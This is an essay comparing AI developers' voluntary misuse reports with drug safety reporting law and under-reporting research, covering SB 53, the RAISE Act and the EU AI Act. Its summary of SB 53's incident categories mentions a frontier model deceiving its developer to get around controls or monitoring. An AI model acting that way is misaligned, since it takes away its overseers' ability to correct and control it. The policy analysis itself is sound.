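# How far to trust AI developers' own misuse reports, judged by the record of drug safety reporting

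## Two systems in which the maker reports on its own product

Pharmacovigilance is the collection and study of reports of harm from drugs already on the market. Regulators need it because trials before approval involve thousands of patients, and some harms show up only once millions of people take the drug. The manufacturer, the company that holds the drug's licence, does much of the daily work. Doctors and patients tell the manufacturer about suspected harms, which it must by law report to the regulator.

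Since 2024, AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have built a looser reporting system. They search for misuse of their models, close the accounts they catch, and publish some of the cases, mostly by choice. Misuse here means a person using a model for a harmful or forbidden purpose, such as fraud or hacking. It does not include a model misbehaving by itself.

When a drug or an AI system contributes to harm, the public learns about it largely from the company that made the product. That company usually knows the most about the harm and has reasons to disclose less than it knows. Drug companies have been legally required to report harms for about sixty years, long enough for regulators and researchers to learn where reporting works and where it fails, so drug reporting is a reasonable standard for judging what AI developers publish.

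### A drug case, from patient to regulator

Suppose a woman develops a severe rash a week after starting a new medicine and goes to her doctor. The rash is an adverse event, which means any harm to a patient after taking a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. The doctor can report it to the regulator, call the manufacturer, or do nothing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes reporting by patients and practitioners as "entirely voluntary", and for drugs it calls such reports spontaneous. A manufacturer that hears of the case, however, must submit it.

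The company turns the doctor's phone call into an individual case safety report, the record of one patient. Lewis and McCallum (2019), who were employees of the large manufacturers Novartis and Roche, describe this work from the company's side in *Utilizing Advanced Technologies to Augment Pharmacovigilance Systems*. The company compares age, sex, treatment dates, reaction and outcome to check whether it already has the patient on file, since the doctor and the pharmacist who dispensed the medicine may both have reported the case. Staff then put the reaction into standard medical terms and assess the case. Some manufacturers handle more than a million such transactions, including medication errors and quality complaints, which is why the industry has wanted to automate the work.

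If the rash is assessed as serious and the drug's labelling does not mention it, a US manufacturer must send the FDA an expedited report within 15 days. It sends other cases in batches, quarterly for the first three years after approval and once a year after that.

For decades the reports went into a database called the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System, or FAERS. In March 2026 the FDA began replacing it with the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single platform for all the products it regulates, and promised to publish reports in real time instead of quarterly. The law firm Morgan Lewis told its clients in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) that the new system does not change what companies have to submit.

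FDA staff search the reports for a signal, a pattern that suggests a possible new harm and calls for further study. A single report of a rash proves little, but forty similar reports about the same drug may be worth investigating. FDA's *Drug Safety Priorities Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) lists the agency's options if the risk is confirmed: changes to the prescribing information, public warnings, compulsory further studies and, rarely, a request that the company withdraw the drug.

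European figures illustrate how much sifting this takes. EudraVigilance, the European Medicines Agency's database for the European Economic Area (EEA), received 1,765,581 reports on marketed medicines in 2025, according to the agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). The agency's team examined 1,201 potential signals in detail that year. The European committee responsible for drug risks assessed 60 confirmed signals from the agency and national authorities, and 26 of them led to new wording in the product information.

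Most of these reports reach the regulator through manufacturers. Companies sent 1,526,106 of the European reports, or 86 per cent, and national authorities sent the rest. The companies' share is probably lower among European patients, because 64 per cent of the reports concerned patients outside the EEA, whom European national authorities seldom hear from. In the United States, the FDA depends on manufacturers even more. FDA's *Reports Received and Reports Entered into FAERS by Year* (2015) shows that 1,289,133 reports arrived in 2014, of which 34,246, or 2.7 per cent, came directly from patients and professionals, down from 4.5 per cent in 2006. The table stops in early 2015, so the present split may differ.

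Britain's Yellow Card scheme has a stronger route for reports that don't go through the drug's maker. Companies must report serious reactions to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), while doctors, pharmacists and patients report by choice. The scheme has collected more than 1.3 million reports since 1963, and the MHRA says the public is now its largest contributor.

A report that arrives through a manufacturer may have started with someone outside the company. FDA's *FAERS Reporting by Healthcare Providers and Consumers by Year* (2015) classifies the person who told the company, and physicians and pharmacists are the professionals who report most often. In the case of the rash, the manufacturer passes on what a doctor saw. The doctor, the patient and the medical notes are all outside the company, and an inspector or a court could in principle consult them.

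### How disasters produced the duty to report

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of an early antibacterial drug as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It had dissolved the drug in a poisonous solvent and done no safety testing, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to provide evidence of safety before they sold a drug. The duty to report harms after sale came a generation later, according to *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025), a paper on what AI regulation could borrow from such systems.

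In the late 1950s, many pregnant women took the sedative thalidomide for morning sickness. Thousands of children were born with severe limb defects, which doctors in West Germany and Australia linked to the drug in 1961. Most of the victims were outside the United States because the FDA had never approved thalidomide, but the scandal led Congress to pass the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in 1962. These required companies to report adverse reactions to the FDA and to show that their drugs worked. Britain also set up its Yellow Card scheme after the scandal.

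AI threat reporting has nothing comparable behind it. Developers began it themselves, and legislators have only started to add requirements. California's frontier AI law (SB 53), for example, requires developers to report a narrow class of "critical safety incidents". Gailmard and colleagues write that the designer of a reporting system has to specify which events count, what the report must contain, who sends it, by when and to whom, and what penalties or protections apply. Legislators and regulators have settled all of these for drugs, but each AI developer decides them for itself for most misuse.

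### An AI misuse case, from flag to publication

Suppose someone spends several days having Claude, Anthropic's AI model, write a program that steals passwords from web browsers. Nobody is likely to report this to Anthropic, so the case usually has to start inside the company, when a classifier flags the account. A classifier is an automated tool that scans use of the model for signs of forbidden activity.

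Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company investigates misuse. Leads come from its detection tools, its enforcement staff, partners who track attackers, and public sources. Human investigators read the activity to work out what the user was trying to do, how, and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. Anthropic then bans the accounts and uses what it has learned to improve its classifiers and rules. Finally, it shares its findings with governments, partner organisations and the public "when relevant".

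For most kinds of misuse, a developer can handle a case from the first flag to the ban without anyone outside the company seeing it. It can close a password thief's account, fix the classifier and stop there, and the great majority of cases probably end this way.

Two sorts of publication come out of the process. Threat reports are sets of case studies of misuse that the developer found and stopped. The main series come from four companies:

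| Company | Start and form of the series |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Since February 2024, in regular collections of case studies |
| Anthropic | March, August and November 2025, then September 2026 |
| Google | Since January 2025, on misuse of its Gemini models, later under the name *AI Threat Tracker* |
| Microsoft | Since February 2024, when it published alongside OpenAI on state-linked hackers; later cases appear within its general reporting on cyber threats |

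Google and Microsoft also sell security services, so they see some attacks from the victim's side as well as through the use of their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on their own logs and on what partners tell them.

Anthropic's most recent misuse report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from influence campaigns and surveillance to biological misuse. One case involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment for not releasing it. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and access keys that programmers had left inside. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customer organisations, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Anthropic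 names tools, aliases and a web address, far more detail than a drug safety database would reveal about a patient. It also warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones.

The other kind of publication is the enforcement count, a total of actions such as accounts banned in six months. Anthropic publishes such totals on its website. A count covers every case of its type that the company acted on, but gives no details of any single case. The drug databases provide both individual reports and totals, drawn from the same records. For AI misuse, outsiders get a few case descriptions and a few totals, with no way to connect them.

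### Where the two fields differ

Drug harms can be hard to recognise, but they do not adapt to avoid detection, and patients with a rash generally want someone to know about it. People who misuse AI models try to avoid notice, and some are good at it. Anthropic writes that persistent attackers continually test its safeguards and try to get around its detection. One attacker in the ShinyHunters case stole an access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks, attacking a French retail chain among others. Misuse through a stolen key appears to come from an innocent customer.

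Victims of AI misuse may also not know that an AI model was involved, whereas a patient knows which pill she took. In another of Anthropic's cases, hackers whom it connects with Russian state espionage broke into at least three companies that run guest WiFi for hotels, redirected the traffic of guests who logged on, and prepared to infect their phones and laptops. Those guests had no dealings with Claude. A guest who later found malicious software on a phone might complain to the hotel or the police, but would have no reason to think that an AI model had helped. There is no real equivalent here of the doctor, who sees the drug and the harm together.

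This leaves the developer with the only full record of how its model was used. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) makes the general point that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems perform after release, and that policymakers and the public cannot access it. But the developer's record covers only its own part of an operation, and no other company involved would have a complete record either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes attackers who combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model.

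AI developers can see far more of how their products are used than drug manufacturers can. A manufacturer knows roughly how many tablets it sold, but it cannot reconstruct a patient's history from its own files and has to wait for letters and phone calls. A developer that runs its model on its own servers handles every request and answer, and if it keeps the logs, it can search them when it learns of a new kind of attack. Anthropic could therefore report that the WiFi hackers were targeting more than 20 organisations, and that the human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions that drove the AI. If developers used these records fully and let someone check the results, misuse reporting could in some respects become more reliable than drug reporting has ever been.

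The logs record what a user asked for and what the model did, but not the resulting harm, which happens elsewhere. In describing the theft of data from an energy company, Anthropic writes that the operators "claimed" to have gained remote control over car chargers in customers' homes. Presumably Anthropic could see what the operators claimed but not whether it was true. And where a developer releases a model for anyone to download and run, there are no central logs.

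### Four things a reader might trust a report for

People who ask whether they can trust a threat report may mean different things, and a report can deserve trust in one respect but not in another.

Some outside evidence supports Anthropic's description of the WiFi hackers case. Microsoft published its own account of the same technique in July 2026, and Anthropic says its identification of the group fits earlier public reporting. Many other details, such as how much of the work the AI did, rest on logs that only Anthropic has.

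Readers may also want to know whether many serious cases are missing. A report can be entirely accurate and still omit the worst operation of the year, because the developer never noticed it or chose not to publish it. Such omissions matter little to a reader who only wants to learn how attackers work, but they could mislead a legislator who takes the absence of bioweapons cases as evidence that nobody is trying.

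Totals and trends are also hard to interpret. The number of banned accounts can go up because misuse is growing, because the model has more users, because detection has improved, or because the company has become stricter. Drug regulators are used to this problem. The European Medicines Agency found that European patients and consumers sent in 11 per cent fewer reports in 2025, but that does not by itself show that medicines became safer. Anthropic concludes that AI's role in cyber operations has become "increasingly autonomous". Its cases may well support that for the attackers it describes, but it picked those cases for being novel, so they are a poor sample for judging how attackers in general have changed.

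Finally, a reader may rely on a developer to have told the authorities in time for them to act. The publication date doesn't show whether it did. An operation that Anthropic stopped in December 2025 could have waited nine months to appear in the September report, whether the police received the file within a day or never received it. European drug regulators can check whether manufacturers report on time, because the database records when each report arrives, and since December 2025 the European Medicines Agency has sent every company automatic notices on how well it meets the deadlines. Anthropic states that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which lets Anthropic decide when to share it and with whom.

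## Which events the law requires makers to report

Drug manufacturers have much less discretion than AI developers over what they disclose. The law defines the harms they must report, sets a deadline for each kind, and gives them little room to withhold cases they find doubtful or embarrassing. AI developers also have some reporting duties, most of them less than two years old, but these mainly cover catastrophes and exclude nearly everything that appears in a threat report.

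### American drug law

In the United States, a federal regulation, 21 CFR 314.80 (*Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, current text in the eCFR), requires manufacturers to report adverse events. These include harm that the drug may not have caused, harm from drug abuse or from accidental or deliberate overdoses, and a drug's failure to work. A manufacturer therefore cannot drop a case because it doubts that the drug was the cause, or because the patient took the drug in a way nobody intended.

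How quickly a company must report an event depends on two tests, the first of which is whether the event is serious. An event is serious if the patient dies, is at immediate risk of death, has to enter hospital or stay longer, suffers lasting disability, or has a child with a birth defect. Other events, such as convulsions treated at home or drug dependency, can also count as serious based on medical judgment. Whether an event was life-threatening depends on the view of the person who first reported it, so the company cannot downgrade the case just because it disagrees with that person.

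An event is unexpected if the drug's current labelling does not list it, even if the company's scientists might have predicted it. A reaction that is more severe or more specific than the labelled one also counts as unexpected. For example, if the label mentions only hepatitis, the death of liver tissue is an unexpected reaction.

An event that meets both tests needs an expedited report. The company must file it within 15 days of first receiving the information, even if it is still investigating. It must investigate promptly and report anything new within 15 days of receiving it. If it can learn nothing more, it must keep a record of its attempts.

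All other events go into the periodic reports, except those from foreign markets, studies and the scientific literature. Each periodic report contains an analysis of the period's cases, a history of the actions the company took in response, and an individual case report for each of these other events. Mild and familiar side effects therefore also reach the FDA, but later. A company that learns of a serious, unexpected event in a study after approval has to expedite it only if it concludes that the drug may reasonably have been the cause.

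The company must keep records of every adverse event it knows about, including raw data and correspondence, for ten years. If it fails to keep records or report, the FDA may withdraw approval of the drug. Failing to make a required report is also a crime under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, punishable by up to a year in prison for a first conviction.

The regulation also protects companies that report. A report does not necessarily mean that the company or the FDA has concluded that the drug caused the harm, and the company may deny that its report is an admission. Without this rule, a manufacturer's lawyers would have reason to argue over every doubtful case before the company reported it. The rule lets the company submit a case without first deciding who was at fault, but it does not stop a patient from suing.

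### European drug law

Under Directive 2001/83/EC, the main EU law on medicines, a company must report every suspected serious reaction within 15 days of learning of it, wherever in the world it happened and whether or not the product information mentions it. It has 90 days to report non-serious reactions that occur in the EU. The reports go to the EudraVigilance database.

Each company must also always have a "qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance" available, a named individual who lives and works in the EU and is responsible for the company's safety system. Regulators therefore know whom to contact, and the company cannot easily claim that a case got lost between departments. For medicines that the EU authorises centrally, the European Commission can fine a company up to 5 per cent of its EU turnover for breaching its safety duties.

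A 2010 reform widened the European definition of an adverse reaction to include harm from medication errors, overdose, misuse and abuse. Misuse is a narrower term for drugs than for AI models. It means deliberately using a drug for a medical purpose against the authorised terms, while abuse means deliberate excessive use. Companies do not have to file individual case reports for overdoses or misuse that harm nobody, but they are expected to collect such cases and discuss them in their periodic safety reports. In both Europe and the United States, manufacturers must report harm even when the person taking the drug ignored the instructions.

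### California's critical safety incidents

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or have started to. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, gives four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
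- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Ordinary misuse could be reportable only as a catastrophic risk, because the law's other categories cover stolen models and models that misbehave by themselves. To meet the definition of catastrophic risk, the developer's model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have done at least one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime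 such as theft or murder with no meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

Under the requirement about human oversight, an attack falls outside the cyberattack category if a criminal directs the model closely, however much damage the attack does. The law also excludes harm from information that was publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and it does not count a fall in a company's share value as property damage.

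A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the California Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so it does not cover every user who threatens to kill someone.

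California's SB 53 sets the same 15-day deadline as the American drug rule. A drug company's 15 days start when it learns that a drug is suspected of causing harm, while an AI developer's start when it discovers an incident. SB 53 does not define "discovering", and a developer could reasonably argue that it has discovered an incident only once it knows that its model contributed to the harm. That may take months when the harm does not appear in its logs.

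The state asks for little information: the date of the event, a short description, why it qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* page links to a portal where developers can file reports confidentially. Members of the public can also use the portal. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

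The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It may not contain much, because so few events are likely to qualify.

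The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report. For any of these large developers, a single penalty would be less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

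Drug companies can deny that the reports they file show fault, but SB 53 has no equivalent rule for AI developers. A developer has to explain why an event qualifies, so reporting a catastrophe comes close to stating that its model materially contributed to mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. SB 53 protects developers mainly by keeping their reports secret. The FDA publishes drug reports with patients' identities removed, so outsiders can study them.

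One provision of SB 53 covers what developers publish by choice. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. A threat report that misdescribed a serious bioweapons case could in principle break this rule. The law has no similar rule for statements about fraud or everyday hacking.

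### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the first version on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it (law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amending bill became law on March 27, 2026 (LegiPlex, *New York Senate Bill S08828*, 2026).

The amendments brought the law close to California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same four kinds of critical safety incident and the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. An earlier Senate version listed "unauthorized use of a frontier model" as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That provision might have covered some of the misuse in threat reports before anyone was hurt, but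 the final definition omits it.

New York's deadline is stricter. New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the codified section, gives a developer 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts that would support a reasonable belief that it has. A company therefore cannot delay the deadline by putting off its conclusion, which makes this wording closer to the drug rule than California's is. Developers must also warn an authority of imminent danger within 24 hours, again only for critical safety incidents.

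Reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. They are exempt from public disclosure, and yearly summaries start in 2028. Large frontier developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law expressly allows them to argue that another person or factor caused the harm. This provision is the closest match to the drug rule on admissions, but it is weaker because it preserves a defence without addressing what a report implies. The office can also consider further reporting requirements by regulation, so the state could widen the duty without a new statute.

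### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act sets a much lower threshold for harm. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

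The Act has two reporting duties. One requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing most of the rules for high-risk systems, in many cases until December 2027. The delay would matter little for threat reports, which mostly concern general-purpose models such as Claude and ChatGPT.

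Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track serious incidents and report relevant information to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have done so. Signatories have two days to send a first report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for the other harms. The deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to require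 a report. Signatories must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved.

It is unclear how far this duty covers misuse. The Act refers to an incident or malfunction of an AI system. A model that competently helps a criminal has not malfunctioned, but "incident" and "indirectly" are broad words that might cover such help. The code's examples of a cybersecurity breach include theft of model weights and cyberattacks, but "cyberattacks" might mean attacks on the developer or attacks carried out with its model. Until the AI Office or a court settles the point, two developers could in good faith read the same duty differently.

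### Child sexual abuse material

The oldest mandatory misuse report in the field is for child sexual abuse material, which US law has required internet companies to report since the late 1990s. The present version of the law, section 2258A of Title 18 of the US Code, covers providers of electronic communication and remote computing services. AI developers that run chatbots also report under it. A provider that gains actual knowledge of an apparent offence must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes reports to the police.

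Providers must report images of child sexual abuse, including computer-generated ones that are indistinguishable from real ones. Since 2024 they must also report child sex trafficking and the enticement of children. A written story would not normally qualify. Providers must preserve the reported material for a year. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that.

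This law works more like drug reporting than SB 53 does. A single image is enough to require a report, and the provider does not have to show that its product caused any injury. But the law does not require providers to look for the material, so a company that doesn't search can legally file far fewer reports than one that searches carefully.

### Canada's proposal

Canada may be next to act. Prime Minister Mark Carney promised in September 2026 that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, after media reports that ChatGPT had coached the person behind the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It was unclear whether he meant a new law or one already before Parliament (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). British Columbia's attorney general has separately asked the federal government to change the Criminal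 Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*).

The Safe Social Media Act, which the government introduced in June, is already before Parliament. The bill (House of Commons of Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026) would require a regulated chatbot service to interrupt the conversation if a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. It does not expressly require the service to tell the police.

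Operators would instead have to describe their practice in a digital safety plan submitted to a new Digital Safety Commission. The plan must give the criteria, "if any", by which the operator decides whether to notify the police that someone may be about to kill or seriously injure another person. It must also give the number of notifications, the police forces that received them and the circumstances. The published version would leave out the circumstances, along with anything else that could prejudice an investigation. Because of the words "if any", an operator with no criteria could apparently comply by reporting that it has none.

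The government could add further measures for such emergencies by regulation, possibly including a duty to notify. But *Bill C-34 at a glance*, by the law firm Osler, notes that operators would not have to search their services for harmful content. The maximum penalty for a violation would be C$10 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For offences such as disobeying the commission's orders or misleading it, the maximum would rise to C$20 million or 5 per cent.

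None of this is in force. A House of Commons committee was still hearing witnesses in early December and will turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The commission does not exist yet. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes an opposition MP who told the House that, by the government's own estimates, getting the regulator working would probably take 12 to 18 months or more.

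### Three cases under each law

Three invented cases show how these definitions apply. In the first, a fraud ring uses a chatbot to write romance-scam messages in several languages and takes $3 million from its victims. In the second, hackers working for a foreign government use an AI agent to break into a telephone company and copy its customer records. A human operator directs the agent throughout, nobody is hurt, and the phones keep working. In the third, a user spends several evenings telling a chatbot how he plans to shoot his former colleagues.

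Each time, the developer notices and closes the account. We assume that the developer is large enough for every law to apply and has signed the EU code, and that the events happen within each law's jurisdiction.

| Law | Fraud ring | State-backed intrusion | Planned shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No report | No report | No report |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No report | No report | No report |
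| EU AI Act and code | Unclear; if the losses are serious harm to property, to the AI Office within 15 days | Unclear; if it counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, to the AI Office within 5 days | No report while nobody is hurt; after a death that the model may have contributed to, to the AI Office within 10 days |
| US child abuse material law | No report | No report | No report |
| Canada's Bill C-34, if passed as introduced | No report | No report | No duty to tell the police; if the operator does, it must include this in its safety plan to the commission |

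The fraud ring does not meet the California test on two counts: people ran the scheme, and the losses would have to be more than 300 times larger. The intrusion does not meet it either, because a human directed it and stolen records are unlikely to amount to a billion dollars of property damage. Even if the agent had worked entirely alone, the developer would have no duty to report until the damage reached a billion dollars.

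The planned shooting is the most troubling case, because no law in the table would clearly require the developer to warn anyone while a warning could still help. American privacy law allows providers to give users' messages to the authorities in an emergency that threatens life, but does not require it. Even if the man went on to kill 60 people, California's definition would probably not apply, because a model that discussed the shooting with him would not have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed the crime unsupervised or escaped anyone's control. The EU would probably get a report, but only after the deaths.

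A drug company in a comparable position would have a clearer duty. If a patient deliberately took too many of its tablets and ended up in hospital, the company would have 15 days to report the case to the European database. The duty would apply even though the patient had misused the drug and only one person was hurt, and even if the company thought something else had caused the harm.

### What remains voluntary

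The cases Anthropic has published look much the same under these laws. In the ShinyHunters case, AI agents did nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider, so it comes closer to California's definition than most. Still, no one would have to report it unless it injured more than 50 people or destroyed more than a billion dollars' worth of property. In the hotel WiFi attacks, a human operator adjusted the agent's instructions, and Anthropic describes no physical injuries. Influence campaigns and surveillance do not fit the American definitions unless they lead to a very different kind of harm. In Europe, some of them might count as breaches of fundamental rights.

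So almost everything in a threat report is there because the developer chose to include it. In the United States, a company could leave out its worst fraud or espionage case, or stop publishing these reports entirely, without breaking any of the incident-reporting laws described here.

Lawmakers have good reasons not to copy the drug reporting duty in full. A drug report uses a code in place of the patient's name and does not put the patient at risk of arrest. A useful misuse report often identifies a suspect and quotes private conversations, some of which the developer will have misread. A duty to report every suspicious user would make developers inform on a very large number of people, and would probably send the police more false alarms than they could handle.

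That objection applies less to anonymous totals and case summaries. Drug law handles the volume by requiring urgent cases within days and the rest later, in batches with an analysis. California and New York adopted a version of the urgent report but nothing like the batches. A developer there must report a catastrophe its model helped cause, but not the thousands of smaller cases that might show one coming.

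## How much harm never enters the record

A drug company's 15-day reporting deadline starts when somebody tells the company about a suspected harm, but most of the time nobody does. Researchers in many countries have measured how many cases go unreported. AI developers mostly have to find misuse themselves, and nobody seems to have measured how much they miss.

### Measuring what the drug databases miss

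Under-reporting is the share of real events that never reach the reporting system. To calculate it, researchers need a count that does not depend on anyone choosing to report. They usually get one through active monitoring, in which staff read the notes of every patient on a ward, or phone everyone who has started a drug, and record each suspected reaction. The researchers then check how many of those reactions are in the regulator's database.

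Under-reporting rate = 1 − (reported cases ÷ actual cases)

If monitoring finds 200 reactions and the database has 12 of them, the under-reporting rate is 1 − 12/200, or 94 per cent. Monitoring also misses some reactions, so the true rate may be higher.

The best-known estimate comes from Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries. The median under-reporting rate was also 94 per cent, and the middle half of the results ran from 82 to 98 per cent.

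The review found only mixed evidence that doctors report serious reactions more reliably than others. In five studies of general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95 per cent for all reactions and 80 per cent for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, it was 95 per cent even for serious reactions. Another 19 studies each looked at a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, with a median of 85 per cent.

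Toxic epidermal necrolysis is among the most serious drug reactions. The skin comes away in sheets, and many patients die. Canada's reporting programme received 25 reports of it between 1995 and 2000. In *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions*, Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues (2004) compared that number with burn centre admissions and hospital discharge records. Fourteen burn centres had admitted 250 patients with the condition, which would mean that 10 per cent of cases were reported. The discharge records showed 4,349 admissions under a diagnostic code that also covers related skin diseases. The researchers estimated that 674 of these were toxic epidermal necrolysis, which lowers the reported share to 4 per cent. That figure depends on their estimate, but even 10 per cent would mean that nine in ten cases went unreported.

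Some newer studies found higher reporting rates. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes an Australian hospital where staff reported 71.6 per cent of 81 severe skin reactions. In two Australian studies of anaphylaxis, a dangerous allergic reaction, the shares were 47.5 and 43.7 per cent. The 43.7 per cent figure counts reports to the hospitals' own systems, so fewer may have reached the regulator. In a Chinese study of cancer drugs, *Active monitoring vs. spontaneous reporting of antineoplastic drug–related adverse drug reactions* (2026), active monitoring found 160 reactions and spontaneous reporting found 50. Most of the difference was in mild reactions; for severe ones, the counts were 20 and 15.

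American reporting rates also vary widely. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2017) compares the number of reports in FAERS with the number expected from each drug's use and known side effects. For statins, the common cholesterol drugs, FAERS held between 0.01 and 44 per cent of the expected events, depending on the type of event. Some other drugs had more reports than expected events, which suggests that the expected numbers are rough.

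So nobody can work out the true total from a count of reports by assuming that 94 per cent are missing. The missing share differs by drug, reaction and hospital, and for most drugs nobody has measured it. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* (2026) still describes the extent of under-reporting as unknown.

### Where the drug reports are lost

Most of the loss happens before a drug company hears anything, so a 94 per cent rate is not evidence that companies hide most of what they know.

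Safety staff at Laboratorios Sophia, a Mexican maker of eye drops, measured underreporting for one of the company's own glaucoma medicines, which was sold in 13 countries (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022, *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*). Over five and a half years, the company sold about 195 million daily doses and received 75 spontaneous reports of reactions. In Peru, researchers phoned 246 patients during their first 60 days on the drug and recorded 94 reactions. Per dose, the researchers recorded more than 16,000 times as many reactions as the company learned of through spontaneous reports.

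That ratio is uncertain because the phone study was small and covered one country, and some of the doses sold were probably never used. Every reaction it found was mild, and most were the eye irritation already mentioned in the product information, which few people would report to a manufacturer. Still, a company can only pass on the cases it hears about, and this one heard about very few. Manufacturers also send some reports late or not at all, but this affects only the small share of cases that reaches them.

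Aung and colleagues cite a review of 50 studies on why doctors don't report side effects. The most common reason was not knowing what needs reporting, followed by lethargy and reluctance to report a mere suspicion. Fear, for example of being sued, ranked well below these. In a survey of physicians, 76 per cent gave as a reason that the reaction was already well known, 71 per cent that it was too trivial and 66 per cent that they were unsure the drug had caused it. The first two reasons do limited damage, since a regulator learns little from another report of a familiar rash. The third does more damage, because a doctor who sees a new side effect will usually be unsure what caused it.

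Patients fail to report reactions for similar reasons. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (2023). In ten, patients did not recognise the reaction, or did not know that they could report it or how to do so. Six studies found patients who assumed that any drug on the market must be safe, and six found patients who thought reporting was too much work. Some patients believed reporting was the doctor's job.

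A legal duty to report does not seem to solve the problem. French law requires health professionals to report serious or unexpected reactions, but *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* (Rolland, Garnier and colleagues, 2021) estimated that only 12.9 per cent of sudden kidney injuries caused by drugs at the university hospital in Angers reached the national database. The patients whose injuries were reported were younger and sicker than the rest. Staff reported about 30 per cent of the injuries linked to antibiotics but a far smaller share of those linked to diuretics, perhaps because doctors expect diuretics to strain the kidneys.

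### What an AI developer can miss

The people who fail to report drug harms are mostly outside the company. AI developers do most of the looking for misuse themselves, so a missing case usually means the developer could not see the misuse, did not recognise it or did not look. An under-reporting rate for AI would therefore be better evidence about the developer than the drug rate is about the manufacturer.

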